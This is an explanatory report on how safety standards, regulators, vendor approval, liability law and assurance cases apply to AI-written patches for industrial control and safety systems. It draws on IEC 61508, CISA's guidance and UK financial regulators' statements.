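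The 2010 edition mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults while a safety system is running, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. That use is closer to an AI applying a patch itself than to engineers testing and installing a patch that a model wrote.

The standard's rules on software tools are more relevant to AI-written patches. They divide the tools that engineers use during development into three classes:

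- T1 tools, such as a text editor, produce nothing that goes into the running program.
- T2 tools, such as a test program, can miss a fault but can't introduce one.
- T3 tools, such as a compiler, can introduce a fault into the running program.

For a T3 tool, engineers need a description of its behaviour and evidence that each version conforms to it. A language model would have trouble meeting this requirement because it has no exact specification and can write a good patch in one run and a bad one in the next, as Claude Code did in the access-control tests. A supplier may also change the model without notice, and Blakley's team tests for such changes. If the evidence is missing, the standard allows engineers to control the effects of the tool's errors instead, which in practice means checking its output.

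An organisation could also treat the model as an author instead of a tool. IEC 61508 requires the people who do safety work to be competent, and a model has no training record to show an assessor. The engineer who submits the patch would then have to answer for it as if they had written it. In either case, the checks on the patch matter more than any general claim about the model.

### Official guidance on AI

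The most complete guidance for industrial systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. It mainly covers AI built into a plant's systems, such as a model that predicts when a generator will fail, and has no section on AI-written patches.

Several recommendations in CISA's guidance still apply to AI-generated patches. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems, because they can produce believable but false output. Humans remain responsible for functional safety. If an AI system only makes recommendations, engineers can put these through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If AI updates control logic, CISA wants a person to be able to intervene at set points, triggered for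 example by a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The guidance advises operators to start on test equipment, then move to realistic rigs with real hardware, and only then use the live system. Logs should identify the AI separately from any human user, because otherwise nobody could later tell whether a model or an engineer installed a change. Contracts should also require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products and let operators switch it off. Those clauses cover AI features in the product, so a supplier could comply without disclosing that a model wrote a firmware update.

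British financial regulators have taken a looser approach. On 19 November 2026 the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk, which are non-binding according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). The regulators encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially hot patching, which avoids interrupting the service. They also tell firms to validate the output of AI systems, which can give different answers to the same question, and say that human oversight must be "capable of changing outcomes".

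That last phrase is a useful standard for a signature. An approver who lacks the time or knowledge to refuse a patch doesn't meet it, even if they sign every form. The standard is hard to combine with automatic patching unless people exercise their judgement beforehand, for instance by deciding which systems may patch themselves and what will stop a rollout.

The statement came out in the same week as the American bank outages, but work on the consultation paper published with it must have begun much earlier. A joint statement in May, quoted in Financial Reporter's *Firms must take action to prevent AI-driven attacks*, had already told boards to account for the greater exposure from systems that were end-of-life or out of vendor support. Soon afterwards Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, wanted banks to patch faster but said it was not "plausible" to regulate their use of AI while the technology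 was still changing, as FStech's *UK regulator warns AI cyber risks pose top banking threat* reports.

In the United States, no guidance or bill written in response to the November outages appears to set conditions for AI-written or AI-applied patches.

### Vendor approval

Makers of industrial control systems often test other companies' updates, such as Microsoft's, against their own products and publish lists of the ones they approve. In the technical report IEC TR 62443-2-3, "approved" means the supplier has accepted a patch and "authorized" means the plant's owner has, because a patch that works on the supplier's test bench may still fail in a particular plant. When a plant's own engineers produce a patch with an AI model, no supplier tests it, so the plant has to do the supplier's testing as well as its own.

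A plant that installs such a patch without the supplier's approval can lose support. The NIST guide warns that installing any unapproved software can have this effect, and that some suppliers' licences and service agreements forbid third-party security products. The risk is greatest for firmware. A plant is usually allowed to change its own control program, but a supplier can reasonably refuse to diagnose a controller whose firmware somebody else has altered. A safety controller's certificate also covers only the versions it lists, so it would not cover an altered one.

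If the manufacturer has closed or dropped the product, the owner loses no support by installing an unapproved patch, but has nobody to call if the patch goes wrong.

### Liability for a failed fix

No court appears to have decided who pays when a model-written patch fails. The operator usually bears the loss first, then recovers what it can under its contracts, which tend to favour suppliers. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the July 2024 outage and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability at a few million dollars. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let much of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence. AI companies' terms also typically make customers responsible for checking what a model produces.

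From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defective update without having been careless. Only individuals can claim, for injury or damage to private property or data. A factory can't use the directive to recover the cost of a wrecked pump, but someone injured by the pump may be able to claim. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, which leaves out most legacy equipment. But a company that substantially modifies a machine without its manufacturer's involvement, and then puts it into service, can itself count as the manufacturer. A plant that uses AI to rewrite a safety function would want legal advice on whether it falls into this category.

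Managers at British banks face personal liability too. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators plan no AI-specific rules because AI is already covered by existing ones, including the regime that holds senior managers individually accountable. In 2018, in a case that did not involve AI, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank had enough assurance that its supplier was ready. A manager who approves a patch because a model or supplier called it safe could be in a similar position.

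### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system or change is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For the overheating cut-out on a motor, one claim might be that the motor never runs while the sensor is on, with a model checker's proof as evidence. Another might be that the relay opens in time, with measurements from a test rig. A reviewer can then challenge a specific claim instead of reading the code without knowing what to look for.

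EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, published a good example of a safety case for a change that nobody could fully test in advance. On 24 January 2002, 41 countries halved the vertical gap between aircraft flying at high altitude, from 2,000 feet to 1,000. The safety case came out the year before. Its four main arguments were that the safety requirements were complete, that the new spacing could meet them, that each country's preparations would meet them in practice, and that the switch itself would not endanger aircraft already in the air. Part of the evidence came from measuring how accurately aircraft held their height under the old spacing. Analysts used those measurements to estimate the collision risk and compared it with a limit of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours.

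An assurance case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Owners of old software can easily make the same assumption.

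Evidence about software needs particular care when it comes from software. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) found that trying changes in stages worked well for behaviour the operator could see. The clearest failures were in backups, audits, monitoring and automated recovery, which the operator could judge only through reports from other software. This is only one case study, but an assurance case for a patch would rely on the same kind of report to show that rollback will work.

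### AI-written changes to safety functions

One position is to keep AI-written code out of safety functions. CISA's warning about safety decisions comes closest to this, although it covers decisions a model makes rather than code it writes. Safety functions are usually small and change rarely, so writing them by hand takes little work. A bad patch to one can also stay hidden for years. A plant relies on its safety system to catch mistakes in its control program, so if one model wrote both, a single misunderstanding could make both fail.

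A ban on AI-generated patches is hard to enforce, because an owner often can't tell whether a supplier used AI, and it doesn't make human-written patches correct. It may also delay urgent repairs, including security patches for safety controllers. In 2017 investigators found malicious software called Triton in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

Others would allow AI-written changes if someone proves that they meet the safety requirements. This is realistic for a short interlock, and a proof is as good for a model's code as for a person's, provided the model did not also choose the property to be proved. The main risk is that this property is wrong, as some were in the Agents4PLC benchmark.

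The remaining position is to judge an AI-written change like any other, as the standards currently imply. This is consistent and avoids arguments about how much help from a model makes a patch "AI-written". But the existing procedures developed around a modest number of changes by people whom an assessor could question, and they rely heavily on human review, which works poorly when the code looks finished.

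In practice the choice depends on the safety level. At SIL 4, IEC 61508 already highly recommends formal proof and expects assessors from a separate organisation, so holding AI-written code to the same rules as other code nearly amounts to requiring a proof. At SIL 1, the standard makes no recommendation for formal proof and accepts assessors with much less independence. SIL 1 is therefore where an AI-written change is most likely to be approved on a signature alone.
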